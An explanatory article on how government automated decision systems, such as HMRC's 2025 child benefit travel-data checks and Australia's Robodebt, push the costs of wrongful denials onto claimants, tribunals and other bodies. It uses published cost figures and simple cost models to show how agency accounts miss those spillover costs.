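# Evaluating automated decision systems when their errors are paid for elsewhere

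## What does it mean for an error to be paid for elsewhere?

An automated decision system is software that makes an official decision or shapes one by selecting, scoring or summarising cases, even if a member of staff makes the final decision. Governments use them to grant, refuse, stop and reclaim benefits, tax credits and visas. *Bridging the gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2024), a review of machine learning in the public sector, lists uses including fraud detection, tax audits and support for job seekers, and hoped-for gains including greater efficiency and reliability. Agencies usually judge their systems by figures they already collect, such as cases closed, staff minutes saved or fraud stopped.

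Much of the expense and lost time from a wrong decision can fall on people and organisations outside the agency that made it. A tribunal hears the appeal, a charity adviser helps with the forms, and the person affected lives without the income in the meantime. A spillover cost is one that a system's decisions cause but that falls outside the budget or figures of the agency running the system. An evaluation captures such a cost only if it falls within the evaluation boundary, which sets whose costs, which effects and how long a period the evaluators count.

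### One stopped payment

Marian is an invented claimant, but the costs in her story are real. They come mostly from Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British disability benefit, because the UK government has published a cost for most stages of a challenge to a PIP decision. They show how much it costs to correct a decision, not how often any software makes mistakes.

Marian receives a benefit of £100 a week and meets every condition for it. Software compares two government databases, finds a different address for her in each, and puts her on a list for checking. The agency writes to the older address. After a month without a reply, a member of staff follows the guidance and ends the benefit. This is the first decision, meaning the agency's decision on a case before any review or appeal. It takes perhaps ten minutes, and the agency's figures record all of it, as one closed case and £100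 a week no longer paid out.

A wrongful denial is a decision that refuses, stops or takes back something the person was entitled to. The opposite error is a wrongful payment, which gives money to somebody who does not qualify. "Wrongful" describes the result and implies no misconduct, since staff who follow the guidance correctly can make either error. A wrongful payment comes out of the agency's budget, so the agency has good reason to look for such payments. A wrongful denial lowers the agency's spending and, until somebody complains, looks the same to the agency as a correct refusal.

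Marian finds out about the error when her rent payment bounces. She rings the agency three times and spends most of an afternoon on hold. The agency pays the staff who answer, and its contact centre probably logs three calls without linking them to the software. Nobody records the time she lost or the fee her bank charged.

Next she asks for an internal review, in which the same agency looks again at its first decision. In the UK this is usually called mandatory reconsideration, and a claimant usually has to go through it before a tribunal will take the case, as Citizens Advice's *Challenging a benefit decision* explains. Stephen Timms (2025), in *Personal Independence Payment*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, put the average cost of one PIP reconsideration at £82, covering front-line staff and local overheads. The median wait was 79 days in January 2026, down from 87 the previous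 October, according to a later answer, also titled *Personal Independence Payment*, from the same ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). So the agency knows about the cost of reconsiderations, but records it on a different line of the accounts from the minutes saved at the start.

The reviewer upholds the decision, and Marian appeals to a body outside the agency, such as a tribunal or court. Two public bodies now spend money on her case. DWP has to prepare its side, and it spent £27.4 million on PIP appeals in 2019–20, according to its reply to a freedom of information request (DWP, 2023). *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*, from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, puts the number of PIP appeals that year at around 95,000, so DWP spent roughly £290 on each. The courts service pays for the judge, the panel and the building. Its average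 cost for each benefit appeal it disposed of rose from £257 to £1,091 between the first and last years covered in an answer from the justice minister Maclean (2022). Over the same years, disposals fell from about 544,000 to 92,000, but the implied total bill fell only from about £140 million to £100 million. A good part of the cost must therefore be fixed, and one appeal fewer would save less than £1,091.

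Benefit appeals that the tribunal finished between April and June 2026 took 37 weeks on average, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Marian wins her appeal, and the agency sends her £4,800 in arrears. Timms (2026) told Parliament in *Social Security Benefits* that entitlement usually runs from the date of claim, so a changed decision normally brings arrears. Marian's award was already running, so her arrears go back to the day the payments stopped and cover the roughly 48 weeks that review and appeal took together.

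That £4,800 is a transfer, meaning money that moved from one party to another (and in this case back again) without being used up. A resource cost is time, labour or goods that are used up. In Marian's case, it was about £370 at the agency, about £1,090 at the courts service, and an unrecorded number of hours for her and whoever advised her. On these rough numbers, the agency bore a quarter of the public cost of its own mistake. The arrears did not compensate Marian for her hours or her bank charge. Rachael Walker of the consultancy Policy in Practice, speaking to The Independent about slow reconsiderations, argued that the government should focus on this personal cost when it tries to cut the backlog.

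### Why the agency's figures miss most of this

Different bodies hold the budgets. DWP acknowledged in its reply that the appeal figures were "just DWP costs" and that the full cost of a tribunal would have to include the courts service's share. The Ministry of Justice's *Social Security and Child Support Tribunal* (2022) confirms that the courts service records that share but its parent department does not. When an MP asked how much of the reconsideration cost went on successful appeals, Timms replied that DWP held no unit cost for them. Each answer may be accurate about its own set of books. But if an agency takes less care over first decisions, it will see a saving, the tribunal will see rising demand, and neither set of books will link the two.

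Quality checks can test whether staff followed the procedure without testing whether the result was right. A checker who opens Marian's file finds a letter, the correct deadline and no reply, and passes the decision. Her current address and her medical condition, which would expose the error, are not in the file. To find it, the agency would need something like a re-decision audit, in which qualified people decide a random sample of cases afresh, whether or not they were appealed. Internal review is meant to catch some of these errors for people who ask for it, but it misses many. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE, found that 75 per cent of PIP appeals succeeded in 2020–21 even though reviewers had been changing more decisions than before. Some of those successes must come from new evidence, and from tribunal panels that often include a doctor or a disability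 specialist. This may clear the original decision-maker of blame, but the claimant was entitled all along. DWP's records are oddly limited here as well. It told the same freedom of information requester that it counts the reconsiderations that change a decision but cannot separate changes in the claimant's favour from changes against.

The losses also arrive late. If the agency tests its software for six months and then writes its evaluation, Marian's reconsideration might finish in time to be counted, but her appeal will not. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2026) reports that one outcome from a 2024 pilot of child benefit checks by HM Revenue & Customs, the UK tax authority, changed as late as May 2026. The lag is growing. According to IFS figures, the average benefit appeal took 18 weeks at the start of 2013 and 35 weeks in early 2026, so an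 evaluation period that would have caught many appeals a decade ago now ends before most of them finish. There were 129,000 open cases in June 2026, 63 per cent more than a year earlier, which suggests that waits will not shorten soon. Some decisions also carry a lockout, a period in which the person may not claim or apply again, so the loss can continue after the dispute over the original case has ended.

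Most people who are refused never appeal. The IFS researchers followed PIP claims through each stage in 2025–26 and found that slightly more than 30 per cent of refused applicants asked for a reconsideration. Reviewers turned down 74 per cent of the requests they completed, 44 per cent of the people turned down went on to the tribunal, and 65 per cent of those won. Applied to 1,000 refusals, these rates give about 300 reconsiderations, 100 appeals and 65 wins. These figures are approximate because some people who ask for a reconsideration already have an award and want a higher one. The reversal rate, the share of decided appeals in which the agency's decision is overturned, therefore describes about a tenth of the people the agency refused. The other 900 include people who were rightly refused and knew it, people whose reviewer corrected the decision, and people who were entitled but gave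 up. These counts don't show how many belong in the last group. The researchers calculate that there would have been at least three times as many tribunal appeals if everyone who asked for a reconsideration had been able to appeal directly instead, and they find no sign that reconsideration reduced the tribunal's caseload by settling more disputes.

Marian did not answer the letter, so the agency recorded her as not entitled. This rule is fairly common. According to the National Audit Office, the tax authority ended payments to people who did not respond in its child benefit checks. An agency does have to act when a claimant has moved abroad or died, but people also fail to reply because a letter was lost, they were in hospital, or the form was too hard to finish. If the agency counts every non-reply as a correct refusal, worse letters raise its measured accuracy, because a longer form puts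 more people off replying and a larger share of checks then "find" an ineligible claimant. These errors can also affect the software. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues warn that early bias can confirm itself when a model's output strongly influences the data used to retrain it. For example, a model retrained on Marian's record would learn to treat having two addresses as a sign that a claimant is not entitled.

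### Externalities, failure demand and the framing trap

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people outside the decision that caused it. Richard Posner (1973) gives an example in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*. A company's work now and then injures strangers. Cheap safety devices would prevent many of the injuries, but the company cannot sell strangers the benefit of not being hurt, so it has no reason to buy the devices unless the law makes it pay for accidents. If courts hold it liable in every case where they should, it buys the right amount. If they mistakenly hold it liable in only 80 per cent of those cases, it treats each accident as costing 80 per cent of the real figure and buys too little. Similarly, a wrongful denial costs an agency only what it has to spend on dealing with the person if they come back.

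Call centre managers have faced a version of the same problem. The British management writer John Seddon noticed that many callers were ringing because something had already gone wrong. He called this failure demand, meaning work that arises from "a failure to do something or do something right for the customer", and separated it from the "true demand" of people who wanted something new. The Open University's *Is some demand unnecessary?* says that failure demand can make up as much as 80 per cent of calls in some service centres. Marian's three calls are failure demand, and so are her reconsideration and her appeal. The idea is useful because this work is easily mistaken for output. A contact centre that answers 3,000 calls looks busier and perhaps more productive than one that answers 1,000, even if 2,000 of the calls should never have happened. A company that pays for both the mistake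 and the resulting call has every reason to trace the call back to the mistake. An organisation doesn't have that reason when its failure demand arrives at a tribunal or a charity instead.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five traps for researchers who try to build fair machine learning. One is the framing trap, which is drawing the boundary too tightly and so failing to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. The paper distinguishes three frames. In the algorithmic frame, researchers ask only how well a model's outputs match its inputs. In the data frame, they also question the choice of inputs and labels. In the sociotechnical frame, they include the people and institutions around the model. The paper's example is a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date. Its designers may guarantee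 that certain thresholds keep racial disparity below some level, but a judge follows the score only some of the time, and perhaps more often for some defendants than for others, so the guarantee may not hold for the people who end up in jail.

Selbst and colleagues were writing about fairness, but the trap works the same way for cost. In the algorithmic frame, the software made no error in Marian's case, because it looked for mismatched addresses and correctly found one. In the data frame, somebody might ask whether a mismatched address is much of a sign that a person has lost entitlement. Only the widest frame includes the letter to the old address, the one-month deadline and the guidance on silence, which turned a harmless flag into 48 weeks without money. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues similarly conclude that evaluators should judge a system by whether it helps officials make decisions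 that serve the policy, not by the model's performance in isolation.

### Posner's rule and the agency's smaller problem

Posner argues that legal procedure should minimise the sum of error costs and direct costs. Error costs are the social costs of wrong results, and he treats them as the probability of an error multiplied by what it costs if it happens. Direct costs, called process costs in public administration, include the time of officials, lawyers and the parties, as well as buildings and paper. This limits how much anybody should spend to avoid a case like Marian's, because Posner would not spend an extra dollar on procedure to avoid 99 cents of error. A fast, cheap system that makes slightly more mistakes than the people it replaced could pass his test, particularly if speed gets money to entitled people sooner. The system has to be compared with the baseline, which is what would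 have happened without it, and human decision-makers also stop payments they shouldn't.

Whether Marian's missing £4,800 counts as a cost to society depends on the purpose of the payment. Posner notes that when a penalty consists only of money, an innocent person's loss is an equal gain to the state, so the two cancel out. By that reasoning, Marian's underpayment would cost society nothing. But he also says that when a law is meant to compensate people, failing to pay them can count as a cost in its own right. Somebody then has to decide how many dollars of spent resources one dollar of underpayment is worth, and the ratio "need not be one to one". This second approach seems right for a disability benefit, which exists to move money to people like Marian, but it requires a value judgement as well as adding up costs.

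Posner also saw why an agency might not solve the problem he had set. He argued that an agency that both brings and decides cases benefits, however indirectly, when a case succeeds, but does not bear the harm of punishing the innocent. He therefore expected it to tolerate more wrongful findings than would be best for society, though he inferred this from incentives and did not measure it. He took this as a strong argument for letting courts review the agency's findings of fact, but such review protects only the people who get as far as a court.

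The difference between the two problems is easy to write down. Let c be what the agency spends on a first decision, and p(c) the chance of a wrongful denial, which falls as c rises. Let a be what a wrongful denial later costs the agency, and s the spillover cost to everybody else. Leaving wrongful payments aside, Posner's problem is to choose c so as to minimise

c + p(c) × (a + s)

while an agency that looks only at its own process costs minimises

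c + p(c) × a

Society should keep adding care until the last pound spent prevents just one pound of a + s. The agency stops when the last pound prevents one pound of a, which happens sooner whenever s is above zero. If the agency also counts each stopped payment as a saving of b, the second expression becomes c + p(c) × (a − b). When b is larger than a, every wrongful denial that isn't overturned improves the agency's figures.

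Suppose an extra check costs £20 a case and, in every 1,000 cases, cuts wrongful denials from 100 to 60. The agency spends £20,000 to prevent 40 errors, or £500 for each. If wrongly refused people challenge decisions, and succeed, only as often as refused PIP applicants in general, the 40 errors would have cost the agency about £2,100 in reconsiderations and appeals and the courts service about £4,300. The check then costs more public money than it saves, and is worth having only if each error costs the claimant and her helpers more than about £340. At the other extreme, suppose all 40 people take their cases to a tribunal. The public cost of the errors rises to about £58,000, nearly three times the cost of the check. The agency's share is only £14,800, so it would still save money by leaving the check out.

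## What did HMRC's child benefit checks count, and what did they leave out?

In 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) was looking for parents who had moved abroad and were still receiving child benefit. It dropped an early check that had kept some entitled people out of these fraud enquiries. Within three months it had stopped payments to 23,794 families, and it later accepted that about 14,400 of them were entitled to the money. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, investigated this in 2026, so both the savings and the gaps in the accounts are unusually well documented.

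### From a flight record to a stopped payment

Child benefit goes to around 6.9 million families and cost £13.3 billion in 2024–25. A claimant must be responsible for a child and, with some exceptions, live in the UK. Parents of 16- to 19-year-olds have to confirm each year that the young person is still in education, but other claimants have nothing to confirm, so HMRC could start paying for a newborn and have no further contact with the family for 16 years. HMRC estimated that overpayments totalled £270 million a year, of which £10 million to £30 million went to people who had left the country. The estimate for people who had left counted only losses within a single year.

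The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, holds passenger details that airlines send before departure. HMRC gave it claimants' names, birth dates, addresses and National Insurance numbers. The Home Office compared these with the passenger details and sent back a list of people who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more.

A match of this kind is weak evidence. The records show who intended to fly, including people who cancelled or missed the flight. One family did not use their booking because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. The UK does not collect border control data on people as they leave. The matching also covered only air travel, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry looked as if it had never returned.

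The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could not establish where someone lived, and HMRC added its own checks for a pilot in 2024. A random sample of 200,000 claimants produced 4,262 matches. HMRC removed 79 for simple reasons, such as the claimant having died. Experienced staff then checked the rest in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, which employers use to report wages and deduct tax, and removed another 527 who seemed to have kept working in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and wrote to ask for proof of residence. It eventually judged 2,245 of them, or 61 per cent, to be ineligible, compared with about 50 per cent in its other child benefit enquiries.

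HMRC saw this high rate as confirming its decision to suspend payments immediately, before hearing from the claimant. But the 61 per cent was the share among people who had already been through the PAYE check. Without that check, the same 2,245 people would have been 54 per cent of a larger group.

### What changed before the 2025 rollout

HMRC had planned to run the full exercise with staff from its tax credits work, who knew how to investigate claims, but they were not free in time, so it used temporary staff. It judged the PAYE check too complicated for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of an enquiry, by which time the family would have gone weeks without the benefit. Operations, analysis and policy staff agreed to this change at a workshop in May 2025. An internal audit later found that no senior official was responsible for the exercise and that nobody had formally assessed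 the risk.

The workshop also agreed a longer form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Some people who move to Europe keep their entitlement under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and HMRC needed more information to identify them. The form grew from 14 questions on five pages in the pilot to 73 questions on 14 pages. HMRC sent it untested to everybody with a European destination, probably the majority of those it contacted.

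In another, accidental change, the Home Office searched five years of flights instead of the 12 months covered in the pilot. HMRC did not notice until the rollout had begun, because about the same share of claimants matched as before. The longer search period raised the chance of flagging a parent for an absence that ended before the child was born.

HMRC opened between 200 and 450 enquiries a week in August 2025, then sped up sharply in mid-September. Claimants had a month to reply, so the deadline had passed for only about 960 enquiries by then. Calls from claimants climbed through October, and HMRC realised around the middle of the month that something was wrong. It still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, before stopping at the end of the month.

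HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end claims. It said staff took each of these steps, following guidance and allowing for circumstances such as a request for more time. That may be accurate, but software selected the cases, so it was still an automated decision system. Before payments were suspended, the early checks that remained removed only 2,077 of 40,537 matches, or 5 per cent.

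### What went into the 14:1 return

HMRC used the pilot to project gross savings of £366 million over five years, assuming it would find around 75,000 ineligible claims. Adding some smaller child benefit checks brought the total to £389 million in savings for £28 million in costs, a return of about 14:1. The Cabinet Office and the Treasury usually expect at least 3:1 from work against fraud and error.

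This kind of return is the fraud and error prevented per £1 spent on counter-fraud activity, so it counts only the agency's own spending as a cost. The National Audit Office does not itemise the £28 million. A Treasury minister, Tomlinson (2025), in *Child Benefit*, told Parliament that the government was paying for 180 extra counter-fraud staff. £28 million is about £31,000 per person per year for 180 people over five years, which would cover little beyond their pay. By June 2026 HMRC had still not calculated the revised cost of running the checks or the cost of fixing the problems.

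When an MP asked about the review of suspended cases, Tomlinson (2026) replied in *Child Benefit* that it used resources already allocated to the exercise. The review may not have cost extra, but staff could not open new cases while they were reopening old ones. HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year, and estimated that the 2025 rollout saved £60 million.

The £60 million is partly a forecast too. It is about £6,300 for each of the roughly 9,500 claims that HMRC then expected to be ineligible. At 2026–27 rates of £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further child, a family of average size receives about £40 a week, so £6,300 is about three years of payments. HMRC must be counting money it would otherwise have paid in later years, past overpayments it hopes to recover, or both. The true saving depends on how long HMRC would have taken to find these claims without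 the checks.

HMRC recorded much less about the burden its checks placed on other people. It handled over 22,500 calls from claimants between August 2025 and February 2026, nearly one for every enquiry, but tracked nothing else about the help they received. It asked families for travel tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a patient summary from their doctor, so schools and surgeries had to produce paperwork too. Members of Parliament (MPs) also took up cases, and HMRC relied partly on their complaints to learn that the form was causing trouble. The auditors give no figure for the time any of this took.

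HMRC could not calculate how long families had waited for their payments to resume. Instead it cited low numbers of complaints and its compensation bill, which stood at £3,200 for 51 people in April 2026. Neither is a good measure, because complaints about child benefit as a whole did not rise even as calls about these enquiries increased, and HMRC paid compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress.

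HMRC had considered the effect on entitled families before the rollout, and expected a "small additional administrational burden" for less than 1 per cent of recipients. It thought this better than asking every claimant to reconfirm their eligibility periodically. Targeted checks can indeed save the public a lot of time if they are well targeted. If 6.9 million families each spent five minutes confirming their eligibility, they would use 575,000 hours, or 40 hours for every entitled family whose payments HMRC suspended in 2025.

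### The measured error rate depended on the month

In January 2026 HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs that staff had so far confirmed 1,109 claims as ineligible, just under 5 per cent of the total. Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee that questioned him, replied that this was "a lot of pain to have gone through". Marks expected the share to settle between 30 and 50 per cent, as the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records. He was right. A letter to the committee from Marks (2026), dated 2 September, gives the count month by month:

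| Month | Confirmed eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| November 2025 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 8% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

HMRC was checking the same families throughout this period, but it could clear entitled people faster than it could close the cases of ineligible ones. At the end of October it brought back a simplified PAYE check, which restored 5,327 payments by the middle of November, and it let other families confirm their eligibility over the phone. The case of a claimant who had moved to Spain and ignored the letter took much longer, because HMRC had to wait for the deadline, which it had just extended by four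 weeks. The ineligible total therefore stayed flat through December, then rose by 8,600 in two months as HMRC ended the claims of people who had not replied.

The effect is easy to reproduce. Let E be the number of eligible families and I the number of ineligible ones, and let e and i be the fractions of each group whose cases are closed by the cut-off date. The measured share is then

(I × i) ÷ (I × i + E × e)

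The formula gives the true share only when e and i are equal. By the end of December HMRC had closed about 89 per cent of the eligible cases (e) and 11 per cent of the ineligible ones (i). With 14,400 eligible and 9,300 ineligible families, the formula gives about 7 per cent, close to HMRC's own figure of 8 per cent.

An evaluator who had to report in December could still have honestly given a range. The final share of cases found ineligible would have been 4 per cent if every open case had turned out to be eligible, and 46 per cent if every one had turned out to be ineligible. With a range that wide, MPs could at least have seen how uncertain the result was.

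The figures also changed because HMRC corrected its data after extra quality checks, according to the summary of a March letter in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). In January Marks told the committee that 17,048 families were confirmed eligible at the end of December, but his September table gives 12,800 for the same month. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) described the 17,048 as people whose payments had resumed. HMRC may have restored some payments before it made a final decision on eligibility, which would explain part of the gap, though the table's notes do not confirm this.

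Reviews also reclassified some ineligible cases as eligible, which is why the total fell from 9,600 to 9,300 after February. The same appears to have happened to a much larger share of the pilot's cases. HMRC's evaluation found 933 of the 3,656 people eligible and put the savings at around £17 million, according to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*. By 2026 the figures were 1,411 eligible and £15 million. If HMRC counted in the same way both times, it had reclassified 478 people, or 18 per cent of those it first recorded as wrongly claiming. Tomlinson was still quoting £17 million to Parliament in November 2025.

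### What the families' time was worth

HMRC had no average for how long families went without payment, but its counts allow a rough estimate. Based on the weekly figures, the average enquiry opened on about 6 October 2025. If clearances fell on average in the middle of each month, the average eligible family got its answer about seven weeks later. At £40 a week, that is about £280 in missed payments for each family and £4 million in all.

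HMRC backdated the payments, so families eventually got most of that £4 million back. A family that covered the gap with an overdraft at 40 per cent interest would have paid about £8 in interest. The loss would have been far larger for anybody who missed a rent payment because of the gap. About 1,600 eligible families were still waiting at the end of December.

Nobody measured the hours that families spent on letters, forms and phone calls, so any price for them rests on assumptions. If each of the 14,400 families spent four hours and an hour was worth £15, their time would be worth about £860,000, or £60 per family. With one hour at £10, the total is £144,000. With twelve hours at £20, which might be fair for somebody who filled in all 73 questions and chased a surgery for records, it is about £3.5 million.

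The work for other people adds an estimated £610,000. At £10 a call, HMRC's phone lines cost £225,000. If each eligible family that the PAYE check did not clear needed a school letter and a doctor's letter, at £20 apiece, the letters cost about £350,000. If one family in 20 went to its MP and each case took a caseworker two hours at £25 an hour, that cost another £36,000. The total uncounted cost is then about £1.5 million on the middle assumption about families' time, and £4.1 million on the highest.

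Costs of this size probably don't overturn the case for the checks. A fifth of the £28 million budget is £5.6 million, which can stand in for the cost of the first year. Adding the highest estimate of the uncounted costs brings the total to £9.7 million, against £60 million in savings. The return is then about 6:1, well below 14:1 but still twice the government's minimum of 3:1. It would fall to that minimum if the uncounted costs reached £1,000 for each eligible family. Some families may have suffered that much in debt and distress, but it seems too high for an average after seven weeks without £40 a week.

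The savings are a bigger uncertainty, because many of the 9,300 "ineligible" claimants are people who did not reply. In January Marks told the Treasury Committee that 5,600 enquiries were open because the claimant had not responded to calls or letters, and that HMRC assumed such people had left the country. Most of them probably had. But if 18 per cent of the ineligible group were entitled, the share HMRC reclassified after the pilot, about £11 million of the £60 million in savings would be money withheld from people who should have received it.

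Moving that £11 million from the savings to the costs, and keeping the middle estimate for everything else, brings the return to about 2.7:1. This is a harsh test because it assumes that none of those families would claim again within three years. Reviews had reversed only about 3 per cent of the ineligible total by July, and HMRC expected the outstanding ones to lower the ineligible rate by about one percentage point at most. The checks therefore probably save more than they cost. HMRC could be much surer if it traced a random sample of a few hundred people who never replied, which would cost very little compared with the sums involved.

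### Judging the scheme and judging the missing check

A good result for the whole scheme says almost nothing about whether HMRC was right to move the PAYE check. Let S be the savings and C the ordinary running costs. Let k be the cost of checking payroll records early, and let H be the cost to entitled families and everybody who helps them, with H₁ for the scheme with the early check and H₀ for the scheme without it. The two versions are worth

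with the check: S − C − k − H₁

without it: S − C − H₀

The early check is worth having if H₀ − H₁ is larger than k. The £60 million in savings is in both lines and cancels out, so it doesn't justify leaving the check out. This assumes the check removes only entitled people. In practice it would also let through a few people who live abroad but remain on a British payroll, which is one reason HMRC wanted experienced staff to carry it out.

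If an early check took 20 minutes of staff time at £25 an hour, checking all 23,794 cases would have cost about £200,000. The simplified check later cleared 5,327 families. On the middle assumptions of £60 of time and one £10 call per family, suspending them cost about £370,000, so the early check would have paid for itself. On the lowest assumptions, the suspensions cost about £107,000, and the early check would have cost more than it saved. The number of avoidable suspensions was probably higher than 5,327, because staff had already cleared around 2,500 people by the end of October, some of whom the early check would also have cleared.

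HMRC went ahead without the check, but it could have taught its temporary staff a simpler version in the summer, as it did within weeks once the problems emerged. Its best argument for going ahead is that waiting would also have been expensive, because the 9,300 claimants it judged ineligible were receiving about £370,000 a week between them. If the only alternative had been to wait months for experienced staff, an early start could have been worth some wrongful suspensions, at least in money terms.

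The decision to move the PAYE check also did badly by HMRC's own measure. It was supposed to speed up the exercise but ended up delaying it. HMRC put off about 14,700 matches when it stopped opening enquiries, and did not start again until March 2026. If 38 per cent of those claims were ineligible, as in the cases it had investigated, HMRC kept paying around £220,000 a week to people who did not qualify, or roughly £4 million over the pause, though it may recover some of that.

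The missing PAYE check explains only part of the harm, though it has drawn most of the public criticism. By the National Audit Office's count, HMRC cleared 14,156 families, including 8,829 whom the PAYE check did not remove and who went through an enquiry. The auditors' press notice puts the number of eligible claimants suspended without warning at "over 8000", which seems to leave out the other 5,327. All 14,156 families lost their payments because HMRC suspended them before asking any questions.

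Suspending payments at once, instead of giving people a month to reply, was also a design choice. It stopped about four weeks of payments to the ineligible group, worth around £1.6 million. This is less than 3 per cent of the £60 million, and HMRC might have recovered some of it later anyway. The rule also stopped payments to 14,400 entitled families without warning. Ending immediate suspension would have protected more of these families than restoring the PAYE check, and would have reduced the savings only slightly.

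An average for the whole scheme can also hide a group for which it hardly works. HMRC opened enquiries on 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them, or 90 per cent, were eligible. Many people there fly out of the UK but return through Dublin and across the land border, so the data contain no return flight. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. But 140 cases are plenty to distinguish a 90 per cent error rate from one of 40 per cent. Either nobody looked at the Northern Ireland cases separately, or the PAYE check had already removed most of the people affected.

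### HMRC's defence and the 2026 redesign

Hillier called the rollout "cavalier" (Dunton, 2025, *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*). HMRC has apologised and accepts that it made mistakes, but it defends the exercise. A spokesperson said that HMRC "took swift action to put things right" and had protected tens of millions of pounds (Dunton, *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*). The auditors largely agree, having found that HMRC changed the process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. Gareth Davies, who heads the National Audit Office, said that the episode should not discourage HMRC from trying new ways to reduce fraud.

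HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with a different process. Staff look at PAYE records first, and claimants have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments. If they do not reply, HMRC waits a further month before making a final decision. The opening form has at most 15 questions, families no longer need letters from schools or doctors, and since April they have been able to send evidence online. The Home Office has added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to the data matching, and HMRC leaves out Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland. HMRC began with 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked every case.

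By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, which Marks compared with 39 per cent in the 2025 rollout. That comparison is limited because about 84 per cent of the new cases were still open, and the 2025 figures show how much the rate can change after that point. HMRC also now removes people with British jobs before it opens an enquiry. Removing the 5,327 families cleared by the PAYE check from the 2025 figures raises the ineligible share from 39 to about 51 per cent, so the PAYE check alone would be enough to produce the higher rate seen so far. The clearer gain, which the ineligible rate does not measure, is that entitled people who answer in time keep their payments.

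HMRC planned to revise its estimates of both costs and savings for the Autumn Budget, which HM Treasury published as *Budget 2026* (2026) on 28 October. In September, Marks had warned that savings would fall short of the £350 million the government first announced, but gave no new figure. If savings were half the original estimate and costs were double, the return would still be about 3.5:1.

To make up some of the shortfall, HMRC is working with the Home Office to search a longer period for absences. Marks promised safeguards, including one against opening an enquiry when the absence came before the child benefit award. HMRC also searched a longer period in 2025, but that change coincided with the longer form and the loss of the early PAYE check, so HMRC can't tell how many entitled families the longer search would flag by itself. It could find out by running the longer search on a small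 random sample, with the PAYE check in place and payments continuing until each family has had time to reply.

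## Who paid for the errors of Robodebt, Michigan's fraud system and the Dutch childcare benefit checks?

HMRC realised within weeks that its child benefit checks were stopping payments to the wrong families, and the checks probably still saved more than they cost. Three older schemes harmed people for years before anybody stopped them. Under Robodebt, the Australian government demanded welfare payments back from people who did not owe the money. In the US, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse unemployed people of fraud. The Dutch tax authority reclaimed whole years of childcare benefit over small faults in parents' paperwork. All three agencies took money that people were entitled to keep and treated it as recovered. Their governments later had to pay refunds, compensation or both.

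### Robodebt's arithmetic

Unemployment benefit in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight, and claimants report their earnings every fortnight. Robodebt compared these reports with the totals that employers gave the tax office, which often covered a whole year. If the employer's total was higher and the claimant did not supply payslips to explain the gap, the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights it covered and recalculated the benefit. Officials called this income averaging.

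Suppose a woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of a year and receives the full benefit of A$550 each time. She then finds a job paying A$2,000 a fortnight, tells the agency and stops claiming. She has received exactly what she was due. In a slightly simplified version of the real rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Averaging then gives:

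income for the year: 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000

average per fortnight: 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000

supposed overpayment per fortnight: (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450

false debt: 13 × 450 = A$5,850

The software would calculate that she owed A$5,850 of the A$7,150 she had received, although she earned nothing while claiming. Averaging is reliable for people with steady pay all year, but they have less reason to claim unemployment benefit. It can also miss a real overpayment, although only the errors against claimants turned into debts. If a claimant earns A$200 in alternate fortnights, his average is A$100, so the software would deduct nothing even if he had reported none of his earnings.

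The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that income averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. The scheme looked for overpayments as far back as 2010–11, so people had to find payslips from employers they had left years before. Staff had previously done much of this work by asking employers for records. Robodebt saved staff time partly by passing the work to claimants, some of whom could not do it. Disadvantage, disability or distress kept some people from answering the letters at all, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Private debt collectors pursued some of the debts.

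In its May 2015 budget, the federal government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a wider package of welfare checks that included Robodebt. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, had developed the proposal. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts that in January and February 2015 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned DHS that the scheme would need a change in the law. The law did not change, and the Royal Commission found that the proposal that later went to Cabinet was misleading. Any savings from averaging were doubtful from the start, because the government could not keep money it had no legal right to collect.

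### Tribunal rulings that DHS neither appealed nor followed

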